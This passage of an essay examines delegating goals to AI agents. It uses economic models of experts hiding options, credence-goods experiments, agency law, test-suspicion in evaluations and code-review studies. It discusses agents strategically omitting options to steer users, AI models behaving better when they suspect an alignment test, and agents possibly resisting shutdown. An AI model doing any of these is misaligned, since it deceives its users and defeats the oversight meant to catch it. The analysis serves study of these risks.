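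If the owner picked one machine herself without knowing θ, she would do best with 0.5 and lose about 0.083 on average. If she let the employee buy whatever he liked, he would always overshoot by 0.1 and she would lose 0.1², or 0.0100. Delegating is clearly better, and she can improve on it by setting a cap c. He then buys θ + 0.1 when the cap allows it and c when it doesn't, so her expected loss is

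L(c) = 0.01(c − 0.1) + [0.001 + (1 − c)³]/3.

The first term covers the jobs where the employee gets his favourite, and the second covers those where the cap limits him. The slope of L is 0.01 − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 0.9. That cap limits him when θ is above 0.8, and those jobs need 0.9 on average. The owner's expected loss is 0.008 + 0.002/3, or about 0.0087. The employee loses nothing until θ reaches 0.8 and (θ − 0.8)² after that, so his expected loss is 0.2³/3, or about 0.0027.

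### Hiding the options in the middle

Holmström's principal knows every action the agent could take. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, drop that assumption. Their principal has an awareness set, the options she knows to exist, and she can permit only actions she can name. The game has four steps:

1. The agent reveals as many further options as he likes, which enlarges her awareness set.
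2. The principal picks a delegation set from the options she now knows.
3. The agent observes the state.
4. The agent takes an action from the delegation set.

Suppose the factory owner knows of no machine rated strictly between 0.8 and 1.0. The employee has the full catalogue but doesn't show it to her. The owner can no longer set her ideal cap of 0.9, so she must either set the cap at 0.8 or allow 1.0 as well.

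If she stops at 0.8, her expected loss is L(0.8) = 0.007 + 0.009/3 = 0.0100. If she also permits 1.0, the employee buys his favourite for jobs up to 0.7 and then stays at 0.8 until θ reaches 0.8, where his favourite, 0.9, is halfway between the two machines. For more demanding jobs he buys 1.0. Her expected loss is then 0.007 + 0.1³/3 + 0.2³/3, also 0.0100. She is indifferent, and Auster and Pavoni assume that she breaks ties in the agent's favour, so she permits 1.0.

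The employee loses 0.1³/3 on the jobs between 0.7 and 0.8 and twice that on the harder ones, for a total of 0.0010. Keeping quiet has cut his expected loss from 0.0027 to 0.0010 and raised hers from 0.0087 to 0.0100. She now does no better than if she had given him complete freedom. She can't tell, because 0.0100 is the best she can get from the machines she knows about.

The employee can hide too many machines, because he sometimes wants a mid-range one himself. He does best by hiding only those from about 0.817 to 0.983, so he would show the owner the few machines just outside that range. That would reduce his loss to 0.0009 and hers to 0.0095.

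He hides the moderate machines because the owner would refuse the extreme one if she knew about them. An agent choosing a host for Nikos's conference site could do the same by showing him a free service that often goes down and a very expensive one, and leaving out the ordinary service in between. If the agent picks which choices an interface displays, it controls the first of the four steps.

The owner needs little knowledge to prevent this. If she knows of a machine rated exactly 0.9, the employee can't gain by hiding anything, so he shows her the whole catalogue. If the closest one she knows is rated 0.87, he can hide only machines within 0.03 of 0.9. Auster and Pavoni prove a general version of this result for cases where a fully informed principal would permit everything up to a cap.

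Agents also reveal options selectively in other models. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a principal who buys from a contractor without knowing his costs. If the costs she hasn't thought of are all higher than the ones she knows, contractors with those costs tell her about them, because otherwise she would offer them nothing worth accepting. If she has overlooked only lower costs, no contractor tells her. Lei and Zhao, in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, find that less aware investors tend to give an expert more discretion, which gives the expert more reason to keep them unaware.

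A buyer can usually learn something from what a seller leaves out. If a car dealer doesn't mention the mileage, it's probably high. Francetich and Schipper cite earlier work by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper in which this inference fails because the buyer doesn't know there was anything to mention. Nikos couldn't have found his agent's silence about double-blind review suspicious, since he wasn't thinking about it.

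### Permitting and forbidding

The owner could instead give the employee a list of machines he may not buy. If she knew the whole catalogue, this would have the same effect as listing the machines he may buy. If she doesn't, he may buy any machine she has never heard of, and telling her about one can only lead her to forbid it. In Auster and Pavoni's model, the principal therefore lists what she permits.

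How much she loses by relying on a list of prohibitions depends on the bias. In the worked example she can't lose much, because the employee never wants to be more than 0.1 away from what she wants. With a bias of 0.4, her best cap would be 0.6 and her expected loss about 0.075, compared with 0.16 if she gave the employee complete freedom.

Goal-level delegation works like a short list of prohibitions. Nikos's agent may build anything that meets the goal, except what he has ruled out. If he listed the permitted designs instead, he would have to do much of the designing himself.

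The owner might avoid this problem by permitting "any machine with a rating up to 0.9", which covers machines she has never heard of and restores her best cap. Auster and Pavoni accept that a principal might describe permitted actions indirectly like this, but say that it could help or hurt her depending on details she is unaware of. For instance, a machine rated 0.9 might be too loud to run at night. That can't happen in their example, where a single number captures everything the owner cares about. Nikos could limit his hosting bill with a number, but he couldn't arrive at double-blind review that way.

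The result also requires that the principal has never thought of the missing options. If the owner knew that machines rated between 0.8 and 1.0 might exist, and was unsure only whether anyone sold them, she would permit everything up to some cap, whatever the employee showed her. He might still get her to set a higher cap by leaving her unsure, but he couldn't create the gap.

### Adjusting the contract later

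People often know they are missing something without knowing what it is. Economists call this introspective unawareness. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective unawareness and observable choice*, shows that such a person can be unwilling to commit to future choices, even with a plan that specifies what to do in each circumstance.

Auster and Pavoni also consider a looser contract for such a principal. She fixes a delegation set as before, but after the agent has seen the state, he may propose an option she hasn't permitted. She can accept it or require him to choose from the original set.

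Suppose the job needs a machine rated 0.75. The employee wants one rated 0.85, which the owner has never heard of, and proposes it. She infers that he prefers it to both the 0.8 and the 1.0, so the job must need a rating between 0.725 and 0.825. Averaged over that range, she would lose 0.0065 with the new machine and 0.0102 without it, so she agrees.

An owner who knew the whole catalogue would infer more from the same proposal. Since he could have asked for 0.84 or 0.86, she would conclude that the job needs exactly 0.75. She would refuse, he would buy the 0.8, and she would lose 0.0025 instead of 0.0100. The less informed owner is therefore wrong to agree here. But when the job needs 0.85 and he proposes 0.95, she is right to agree, because otherwise he would buy the 1.0 and her loss would more than double. Over all the possible jobs, her expected loss falls from 0.0100 to 0.0093 and his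 from 0.0010 to 0.0003, because she infers so little from his proposals.

A drawback of the clause is that it gives the employee more reason to keep quiet at the start. Suppose the owner initially knows of no machine between 0.75 and 1.05. Without the clause, the employee would reveal enough machines in that gap to narrow it to the width he likes best, and her loss would be 0.0095. With the clause, he would reveal none at first and then propose whichever suited him, and her loss would be 0.0098. Auster and Pavoni calculate that she is better off with the clause as long as the gap extends no more than about 1.21 times the bias (0.121 here) on each side of her ideal cap.

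When an AI agent stops halfway through a job to ask for approval of a new idea, its user is in the owner's position and has to judge one proposal without knowing what else the agent might have proposed. Under this model, the user should often agree anyway, as long as the agent's bias is small and the user already knew most of the options.

### A survey of Italian investors

The best evidence on whether advisers behave like this comes from banking. In *Limited Awareness and Financial Intermediation*, Auster and Pavoni (2022) adapted their model to investors choosing a financial adviser, then surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors online about their experiences between 2007 and 2017. Advisers had room to exploit ignorance, since household surveys from the 1990s cited in the paper found that nearly 95% of Italians had heard of current accounts, 65% of stocks, and only half of mutual funds.

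Auster and Pavoni scored each investor's knowledge with 17 questions and compared the scores with what the investors said their advisers had offered. Less knowledgeable investors reported being offered fewer products and considered the range more extreme. They also bought riskier, more exotic products that were harder to sell. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, income, education and stated willingness to take risks.

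This result matches the model's prediction, but it doesn't show that advisers hid anything. The investors described offers from memory, sometimes years later, and someone who knows little about finance may not recognise or remember a moderate product that an adviser did mention. Advisers might also show beginners fewer products to avoid confusing them, although that wouldn't explain why the products seemed more extreme.

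In this version of the model, advisers disclose more when the investor is more likely to see a second adviser. Auster and Pavoni also suggest that a regulator could get advisers to reveal several more products by teaching investors about a single well-chosen one, for the same reason that knowing of one machine rated 0.9 protects the factory owner. Users of AI agents can get a second proposal for very little money, but two agents built on similar models may well leave out the same options.

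### Getting an expert to reveal everything

Auster and Pavoni's principal accepts some concealment. Piermont (2024), in *Iterated Revelation*, looks for a contract that would make an expert reveal everything she knows, and finds a fairly simple one.

In his example, an investor relies on a broker. There are three assets, α, β and γ, and the exchange rate is equally likely to turn out good or bad. The broker's commission on each asset is fixed, but the investor's return depends on the exchange rate.

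| Asset | Investor, good rate | Investor, bad rate | Broker, either rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| β | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| γ | 2 | 0 | 4 |

At first it hasn't occurred to the investor that exchange rates matter. He knows only what each asset pays on average, which is 2 for α, 3 for β and 1 for γ. He chooses β, so he gets 3 and the broker gets 2.

If the broker tells him about exchange rates, he can make his choice depend on them. He will want α when the rate is good and β when it is bad, which gives him an average payoff of (4 + 6)/2 = 5. The broker would then average (0 + 2)/2 = 1, half of what she gets by staying silent, so she doesn't tell him.

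Piermont's solution is for the investor to sign a contract for β first and promise that it will stand unless the broker agrees to replace it. After she has told him about exchange rates, he can propose only contracts that pay her at least 2. The best of these for him is γ in the good state and β in the bad, which gives him (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and her (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Both do better than if she had kept quiet. (The March 2024 text prints a different contract here, α in the good state and γ in the bad, but by its own table that would pay the investor only 2.)

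The procedure then repeats. In each round, the expert may reveal something new and the decision maker proposes a new contract, which replaces the old one only if she agrees. They stop when she refuses a proposal or has nothing more to reveal. If the decision maker wants the best guarantee against the worst case, he should propose whatever looks best to him in each round, as though nothing more were coming, so he doesn't need to guess what she is holding back.

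The broker earns more by revealing things slowly. Suppose the investor has never heard of β either, so he starts with α, which pays him 2 and her nothing. If she reveals everything at once, he proposes α in the good state and β in the bad, and she gets 1. If she mentions only β, he switches to it and she gets 2. When she then brings up exchange rates, he ends up with 4 and she with 3. *Eliciting Awareness* (Piermont, 2023), an earlier version of the work, uses the term "awareness rent" for the extra that the decision maker pays the expert because he started out ignorant.

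The arrangement works only if the investor keeps his promise. Once he knows about exchange rates, he would like to abandon the contract for β and take his 5, and a broker who expects him to do so will never mention them. An ordinary enforceable contract, which the two sides can renegotiate if both agree, provides enough commitment. Piermont proves that no arrangement relying on voluntary disclosure can guarantee full revelation with less commitment. A politician who asks a scientist to advise on a bill can't credibly give her a veto over later drafts, so nothing guarantees that the scientist will reveal everything.

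### Understanding an option once someone reveals it

In both models, a person who hears about an option can judge it. Auster and Pavoni's principal "fully understands the options that are revealed to her". In Piermont's model, a revelation never changes what the decision maker thinks of the contracts he could already write. Piermont says this excludes any new idea that "upends what he already understands".

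Suppose, in his own example, that the broker tells the investor about exchange rates and the investor gets their effect backwards, so that he swaps each asset's payoffs in the good and bad states. All his averages are still right, and nothing he knew before would alert him to the mistake. He would propose β in the good state and γ in the bad, expecting an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, but would get nothing in either state. The broker would still get 3, so she would have no financial reason to correct him. The rule that a new contract needs her consent protects her income but not his, so he has only his own judgement to rely on.

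Nikos comes closer to the models' assumption because he needed only a reminder about double-blind review. If an organiser had never heard of it and had to learn about it from the agent, the agent's explanation could influence her as much as its choice of options.

A revealed option is also harder to judge than a reported bug. To confirm that an alternative design is better, a user has to predict how it would perform, or pay for a second version and try it. AI agents have made second versions much cheaper, which helps with websites but not much with pensions or mergers.

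### What counts as an AI agent's bias

In these models, the agent's bias is the difference between the action he prefers and the one the principal prefers. He knows what he wants and what she is unaware of, and he considers both when choosing what to reveal. A broker's bias has an obvious source, the commission.

An AI agent earns no commission, but its training could give it a similar bias. Training on people's ratings may push it towards designs that look good at first sight, as Wentworth feared. A developer that sells hosting could also train its agent to recommend that hosting. In either case, the agent might favour some options consistently enough for the economic models to apply.

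Agents may leave out many options simply because they never considered them. Nikos's agent may have made reviewing single-blind because that pattern was more common in its training data, without considering the alternative. The result departs from what he wanted, just as a biased agent's choice would, but the agent hasn't withheld anything. Nikos could fix this without a special contract by asking the agent what other kinds of reviewing there are. Piermont's promise would achieve nothing with such an agent, because it works only on an expert who cares which contract is in force.

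Someone could try to tell these cases apart by experiment. An agent that hides options strategically should leave out moderate ones that would make its preferred option look excessive, and should do so more often for users who seem to know little. An agent working from habit should leave out unusual options whoever is asking. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) analyses a bias that would fit the second agent. Its "conservative" agent wants roughly what the principal wants in ordinary circumstances but adjusts too little in unusual ones. Such an agent might serve Nikos well if his conference were typical, but badly if it had some odd requirement.

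The size of the bias may matter more than its source. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a principal who knows every option but doesn't know how likely each state is, and who wants to limit her loss in the worst state. If the bias b is at most half the range of states, no fixed delegation set can guarantee her a loss below b², and she could get the same guarantee by letting the agent choose freely. Choosing the delegation set at random cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 when b is 0.5, but makes almost no difference when b is 0.1. The same random rule is still best if she knows only an upper limit on the bias.

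That would help users who had such a limit, since they could let a nearly unbiased agent choose freely and lose very little. Nikos has no such limit for his agent. To get one, someone would have to compare many of the agent's choices with what its users would have chosen had they known all the options, and users can't readily say what they would have chosen.

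## The case for judging the agent instead of its work

One way to judge an agent is to compare many of its choices with what its users would have wanted. Some people think users should rely on such judgements instead of inspecting each piece of work, as patients already do with surgeons. Someone who needs a heart operation can't assess the surgeon's technique, even afterwards, but she can find out whether he holds a licence, how many of his patients survived and what he stands to lose if he is careless. She can sensibly let him operate on that basis.

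Unlike inspection, an agent's track record can account for mistakes the user wouldn't know to look for. A surgeon's survival rate, for example, reflects every mistake that kills patients, including mistakes no patient has heard of. Suppose 500 organisers had used Nikos's agent to build conference sites and 30 had come to regret it. Nikos could estimate his own risk at about 6% without knowing what went wrong for the 30. Wentworth objected that a client must be able to recognise an expert before hiring one. A record of outcomes partly addresses this problem, because comparing two failure rates takes little knowledge of the field.

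### When an expert with other aims is worth hiring

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) works out when such delegation is rational. The model weighs the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach (the problems and options open to it). The principal is uncertain about all three. She delegates if she expects the agent's decision to turn out better on average than her own, and she never has to evaluate the decision it makes. The model assumes that principal and agent both maximise expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues accept is rarely true in practice, particularly of neural networks.

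In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice receives the contents if she opens it and nothing if she doesn't. The average is 2, so she would open it. Bob can first look into a second box, where he learns one value that the first box does not contain. If that value is 8, the remaining values average −1, so he should leave the first box shut. Otherwise he should open it.

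Bob also has his own interests. Whenever he opens a box, he is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 3, and Alice doesn't know which. The table shows her average payoff, with a hostile Bob added for comparison.

| Who decides | When the box gets opened | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Always | 2.00 |
| Bob, sharing her values | Unless he rules out 8 | 2.33 |
| Bob, gaining 4 by opening | Always | 2.00 |
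| Bob, losing 3 by opening | Only if he rules out −5 | 1.83 |
| Bob, wanting her to lose | Only if he rules out 8 | −0.33 |

The two versions of Bob in the paper's example give Alice 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues use a score based on errors and successes and reach the same conclusion. A smaller conflict would do no harm, because if Bob's private gain were below 1, or his private loss no more than 1.5, he would make the same choices as a Bob who shared her values.

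Alice doesn't need to be sure that Bob shares her values either, but the worse his values might be, the more confident she has to be before delegating. If the alternative is that he is the Bob of the example, she does better by delegating when there is more than a 20% chance that he shares her values. If the alternative is that he is hostile, that chance has to be more than 87.5%.

Greater reach can also make up for differing values. In another example from the paper, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can open two good boxes that she can't. She averages 0.67 over her three boxes and he averages 1.90 over his five, so he could charge her 1 per box and still be worth hiring. An agent similarly extends the reach of a user who can't program.

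These results apply to particular kinds of decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that Alice could hand over every decision she might face only if she would be willing to adopt Bob's ranking of any two actions after learning his beliefs and values. They conclude that such broad delegation requires nearly perfect alignment. A user might therefore reasonably let an agent build a website but not manage a pension.

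Alice's probabilities about Bob are an input to the model, which gives a user no method for arriving at them. Herrmann and colleagues suggest she could learn by delegating repeatedly and seeing what happens, but add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

### Services that buyers can't judge even afterwards

Economists have studied how buyers cope when they can learn little from the results. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers can't fully judge even after using them. A buyer can inspect clothes before paying and judge wine by drinking it. But a driver whose car runs again after a mechanic replaces four parts may never learn whether it needed only one.

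*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes three ways to cheat such a buyer. The seller can provide too little, provide more than the buyer needs, or charge for work he hasn't done. Nikos's agent could omit backups, choose a needlessly expensive server, or bill him for tests it never ran.

Dulleck and colleagues tested two rules in a laboratory market with 936 participants. The seller knew whether a buyer had a small problem or a big one, but the buyer did not. Under liability, the seller had to solve the problem. Under verifiability, the buyer could see which treatment the seller had provided, and the seller had to charge the price of that treatment. Theory predicted that either rule would make the market efficient. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, a survey by Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), reports that the basic version of the market achieved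 84% of the possible gains with liability, 16% with verifiability and 18% with neither.

A full log of his agent's actions would give Nikos something close to verifiability. He could confirm that the agent had rented a large server, but not that he needed one. Kerschbamer and Sutter attribute the rule's failure partly to the sellers' characters. In a later experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants cared only about maximising their own earnings. Some cared about the buyer, and others were spiteful or disliked earning less than the buyer. Kerschbamer and Sutter conclude that customers should pay more attention to experts' attitudes and not choose experts on training alone.

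Liability only partly carries over to AI agents. In the laboratory, the rules prevented a liable seller from providing too little, but a court acts afterwards and needs proof. Nikos could prove that he had lost the reviews, and the agent's developer would have money to compensate him. He would have a weak claim over single-blind reviewing, because the agent did what he asked, and he would make no claim over a flaw he never discovered.

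Reputation helped less than liability. When buyers in the basic market could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. Kerschbamer and Sutter also describe a field study in which a researcher made 91 visits to garages with a car that had planted defects. Garages that expected him to return charged less for the diagnosis but did not diagnose the car any better. In about 80% of all visits, the garage missed at least one defect.

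AI agents have an advantage here, because millions of people can use the same model and pool their experience. But pooling doesn't help with faults that nobody notices. In another experiment covered by the survey, buyers who could see how sellers had treated every buyer got too little about as often as those who knew only their own history.

The evidence on second opinions is mixed. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016) found that second opinions reduced unnecessary treatment. When second opinions were made cheaper, buyers sought more of them, but unnecessary treatment didn't fall any further. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) had customers tell computer repairers what another expert had advised, which neither raised the success rate of repairs nor lowered prices.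 AI systems make second opinions very cheap, but these results give little reason to think that low cost alone will help.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran a similar market with copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. Liability again guaranteed that buyers took part, and reputation had small, inconsistent effects. The sellers' instructions mattered most for honesty. Sellers told to be self-interested, or given no particular objective, tended to cheat when they could, while those told to care about efficiency rarely did. In an earlier simulation, reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), AI buyers avoided AI sellers that had no explicit incentive to be honest, and their suspicion was mostly justified.

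Both results support choosing an agent by its aims. They don't show how often agents cheat their users, because the AI sellers were playing for their own points, while Nikos's agent gains nothing by cheating him.

### What the law can and can't do about an AI agent

Patients trust a surgeon partly because the surgeon has something to lose. *Governing AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), examines how much of this protection remains when the agent is an AI system. Kolt draws on the economics of principals and agents and on agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

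A user who specifies only the goal may not know beforehand whether the agent can do the job, or afterwards whether it did so honestly. The law requires a human agent to disclose facts that the principal would want to know. Kolt points out that this duty is hard to apply to an AI agent, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what it "knows".

The instruction also leaves the agent a lot of discretion, since it doesn't specify which customers to target or how to market to them. A human agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Nikos's agent had similar discretion over blind review and did not ask.

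A human agent also owes the principal loyalty. Kolt sees limited but growing evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But companies build these agents for profit, and users may not realise that the company's interests conflict with their own. For instance, an agent might use a customer's confidential information for marketing.

Kolt considers three usual remedies and finds that each falls short:

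- **Incentives.** AI agents don't by default care about money, so bonuses and fines don't motivate them. Training them to care would create the very conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many of their failures also come from incompetence, which a bonus can't cure.
- **Monitoring.** People can't easily keep up with agents that work very fast and on a large scale, and users often delegate a task because they lack the skill to check it. Other AI systems could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults.
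- **Enforcement.** Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter an AI agent that values neither money, freedom nor its good name. Switching one off can be costly once a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

Kolt's argument is a serious problem for the comparison with surgeons, but less of one for the model of Alice and Bob. Alice only needs Bob to want roughly what she wants, whether or not he fears punishment. Penalties can still influence the companies that build and sell agents, and Kolt recommends liability for those responsible for unsafe ones. He also notes that AI agents can keep detailed records of what they do, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. For example, a researcher could watch the same agent perform the same task 1,000 times.

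### What tests and track records reveal

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. These cases show that a leading developer's agents sometimes act against what people want, but not how often. Whether 19 failures is alarming or reassuring depends on how many jobs the agents did. The count also leaves out any misbehaviour that OpenAI didn't detect or didn't publish.

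Testers can calculate a rate because they know how many times the agent ran. But an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reported that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

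Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves in 1% of its other jobs. If it suspects 96% of tests, only about 40 of 1,000 tests can catch it, and it has a 67% chance of passing all 1,000. An agent that misbehaved at the same rate but never suspected a test would almost certainly fail at least one.

A model can suspect it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show that suspicion changed Mythos's behavior. Suspicion would also matter less if Mythos were equally suspicious in ordinary use, because the tests would then resemble its real work. The danger comes from a difference in suspicion between tests and ordinary use, and a high rate in tests leaves room for a large difference.

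Defenders of judging the agent can reply that track records in real use keep growing. Ordinary jobs give an agent less reason to suspect a test, and far more of them occur than any laboratory could run. If an agent completes 300 similar jobs without a serious failure, its users can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such jobs is below about 1%.

That calculation is valid only if someone would have noticed a failure. Hospitals count deaths whether or not the patients understood the operation, but an agent's record consists largely of what its users report. Nikos would have given his agent an excellent rating on the day he accepted the site. The agent must also stay the same for the calculation to hold. Developers replace their models often, and the old version's record may not apply to the new one.

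Following up a random sample of finished jobs would provide better evidence. Specialists could examine a few hundred conference sites six months after their owners accepted them, count the serious faults, and ask the owners whether they would have preferred a design they hadn't seen. Researchers could then check whether test scores and user ratings had predicted which agents did well, and whether those predictions still held after a change of model.

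Researchers could also test for faults in the finished work by comparing what agents deliver to users who seem to know little with what they deliver to others, as in the test for hidden options. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a similar study of taxi drivers in Athens, who took longer detours with passengers who said they didn't know the city. If an agent served both groups equally well, users would have some reason to trust it with work they can't check. If highly rated agents left as many hidden faults as poorly rated ones, Nikos would learn little from even a long record of his agent's work.

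## How well reviewers find faults in code they did not write

A track record includes only the faults that somebody notices, so somebody still has to inspect the work. Programmers have long reviewed their colleagues' code, and many now review code written by agents. Most of them know far more about code than Nikos does, so he would probably miss any fault that they miss.

### What a code reviewer does

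A developer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a proposal for others to review. The reviewer sees a diff, which lists the lines the change would add and remove. They can comment, ask for revisions or approve the change, and someone then merges the approved change into the program.

Suppose Nikos had paid a programmer to review his agent's access rules. One new line in the diff might hide reviewers' names from anyone logged in as an author. To judge that line, the programmer has to find out which pages use it, how the site recognises an author, and what happens to someone who is both an author and a reviewer, and the diff may not show any of this.

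Much of a reviewer's effort therefore goes into understanding the change. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites 2013 research in which Bacchelli and Bird identified understanding as a central difficulty of code review. It also cites Beller and colleagues, who found that only about 15% of the changes that came out of reviews in open-source projects altered what the program did. The rest improved things like structure and documentation. This could mean that reviewers overlook functional bugs, or that the code had few left by the time they saw it.

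In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that reviewing an agent's change looks like less work than programming unaided but demands more understanding. Programmers who don't understand a system find out when they can't get far in changing it. A reviewer can wrongly believe that they understand a change and approve it after it passes its tests, with nothing to correct them. Spinellis adds that language models produce code that looks plausible even when it is wrong. He argues from general psychology and provides no measurements of reviewers.

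### Older experiments with known errors

Researchers need code with known faults to measure what share of them reviewers catch. The classic experiments used programs written by people and are now useful mainly as a baseline.

In 1978, Glenford Myers gave 59 experienced professionals a small program with 15 known errors. Those who read through the code in teams found about 38% of the errors on average. Individual results varied widely, and the most effective methods had two people work separately and then pool their findings. If two reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of catching any given fault, together they can be expected to catch 64% of the faults. They will catch fewer if the same faults are hard for both.

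In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security holes. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not reliably do better.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security and let some of them use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their instructions produced fewer security holes. The assistant was primitive by today's standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often current agents leave such holes. Users may still be overconfident, though, since newer models' code looks at least as convincing.

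### Reviewing code with an AI label

Khojah and colleagues tested whether reviewers behave differently when they think an AI system wrote the code. They recruited 32 practitioners with an average of seven years' experience from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

People had written all of the code, which came from two open-source projects and predated ChatGPT. In two of the four files, a notice attributed some passages to an invented tool called CodeForgeAI and quoted the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with the notice and others the same passage without it, so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

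Participants looked longer at passages that carried the notice. They normally looked at one six-line passage for about 15 seconds, and the notice added about 5 seconds. It added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complicated 25-line passage, but made almost no difference on the shortest and simplest passages.

The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between resting points, because short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. The notice did not change the length of the jumps. Many participants said they had read the AI code more thoroughly, but the recordings show only that they spent more time on it.

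The extra time could come from distrust of AI or from the effort of comparing the code with the prompt included in the notice, and the experiment can't separate the two. Of the 32 participants, 14 said they had used the prompt. Some read it as documentation, to learn what the code was for. Others treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth to check the code against it.

Twelve participants said they applied different criteria to the AI code. Those who trusted AI expected sound logic and looked for poor style or inconsistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. Either group could miss faults it didn't expect.

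Khojah and colleagues planted faults in every file to make the task realistic, but they did not count how many the participants found. The extra seconds may have helped, since an earlier eye-tracking study that they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *An Eye for Trust*. They asked 37 students to review six repairs to a charting program, and varied whether the label described the author as a junior or senior developer and the repair as low or high priority. Students spent a different amount of time on high-priority repairs and rated them as better code, but were no more or less willing to accept them. The author's supposed seniority changed where students looked but not how well they performed.

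### Bugs planted in an assistant's code

Teachers have a reason to plant bugs in an AI assistant's code, because students stop reading the code if it always works. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. The students described a small program in words, an assistant wrote it, and hidden tests checked it.

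If the program failed the tests, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the researchers' software asked the same model for five faulty versions and gave the student the first one that ran but failed a test. One planted bug made a program count every negative number twice. An unplanned bug could come from the student's instructions, as when one student asked the assistant to reverse part of a list that the exercise said to sort.

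When the first program of a session contained a bug, 90% of students fixed it on their next attempt if it was planted, compared with 51% if it was unplanted. This gap overstates how much harder the unplanted bugs were to fix, because students could also respond with a new prompt, which the researchers counted as a success if the assistant's next program was correct before any bug was planted in it. Students who met a planted bug had already written a prompt that worked, so their next prompt was likely to work too. Among students who edited the code themselves, 92% fixed a planted bug and 63% fixed an unplanted one.

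Repairs to planted bugs were also smaller. Half of the students who edited a planted bug changed four characters or fewer, while the median for unplanted bugs was 24. Students facing an unplanted bug more often rewrote their instructions, for instance to correct which inputs the program should accept or to add a missing part of the task. Pădurean and colleagues don't treat the comparison as causal, since the two kinds of bug arose in different circumstances.

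These figures measure how well the students repaired programs after being alerted to a fault. The researchers had warned them to expect mistakes, and the tests showed when a program failed and on which input. The high success rate with planted bugs supports Christiano's point that people can easily deal with a fault once someone has pointed it out. It doesn't show how many of these beginners would have spotted the double counting in a program they had no reason to suspect.

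Nikos's situation is harder than either case. Some students also left out part of what was wanted, but they had tests based on the teacher's full description, and he had none.

### How developers check agents' work

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 had no teacher's tests either. They gave agents small tasks, seldom watched them run, and did most of their checking at the end.

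The developers checked code more or less strictly depending on what it was for. One read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on that developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. The developers were slowed down because they had not written the code themselves, and one spent a long time working out how to change something as small as a font size. If they asked the agent for a correction, they might have to review all the code again, since the agent could also have changed something that had been fine.

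Besides trusting passed tests, the developers used three other shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some skimmed the output for anything odd, such as a function that seemed unnecessary. Some trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

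Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and that may be fair for an expert working in a familiar field. Skimming works if the reader can recognize code that looks odd. Someone who delegates a goal in an unfamiliar field has to use the last shortcut for nearly everything. Even reading every line may not help such a user much, as may have been the case for the developer who was new to Go.

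### A company that doubled its output

The interviews can't show how review changes when agents write most of the code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, about 90% of the pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

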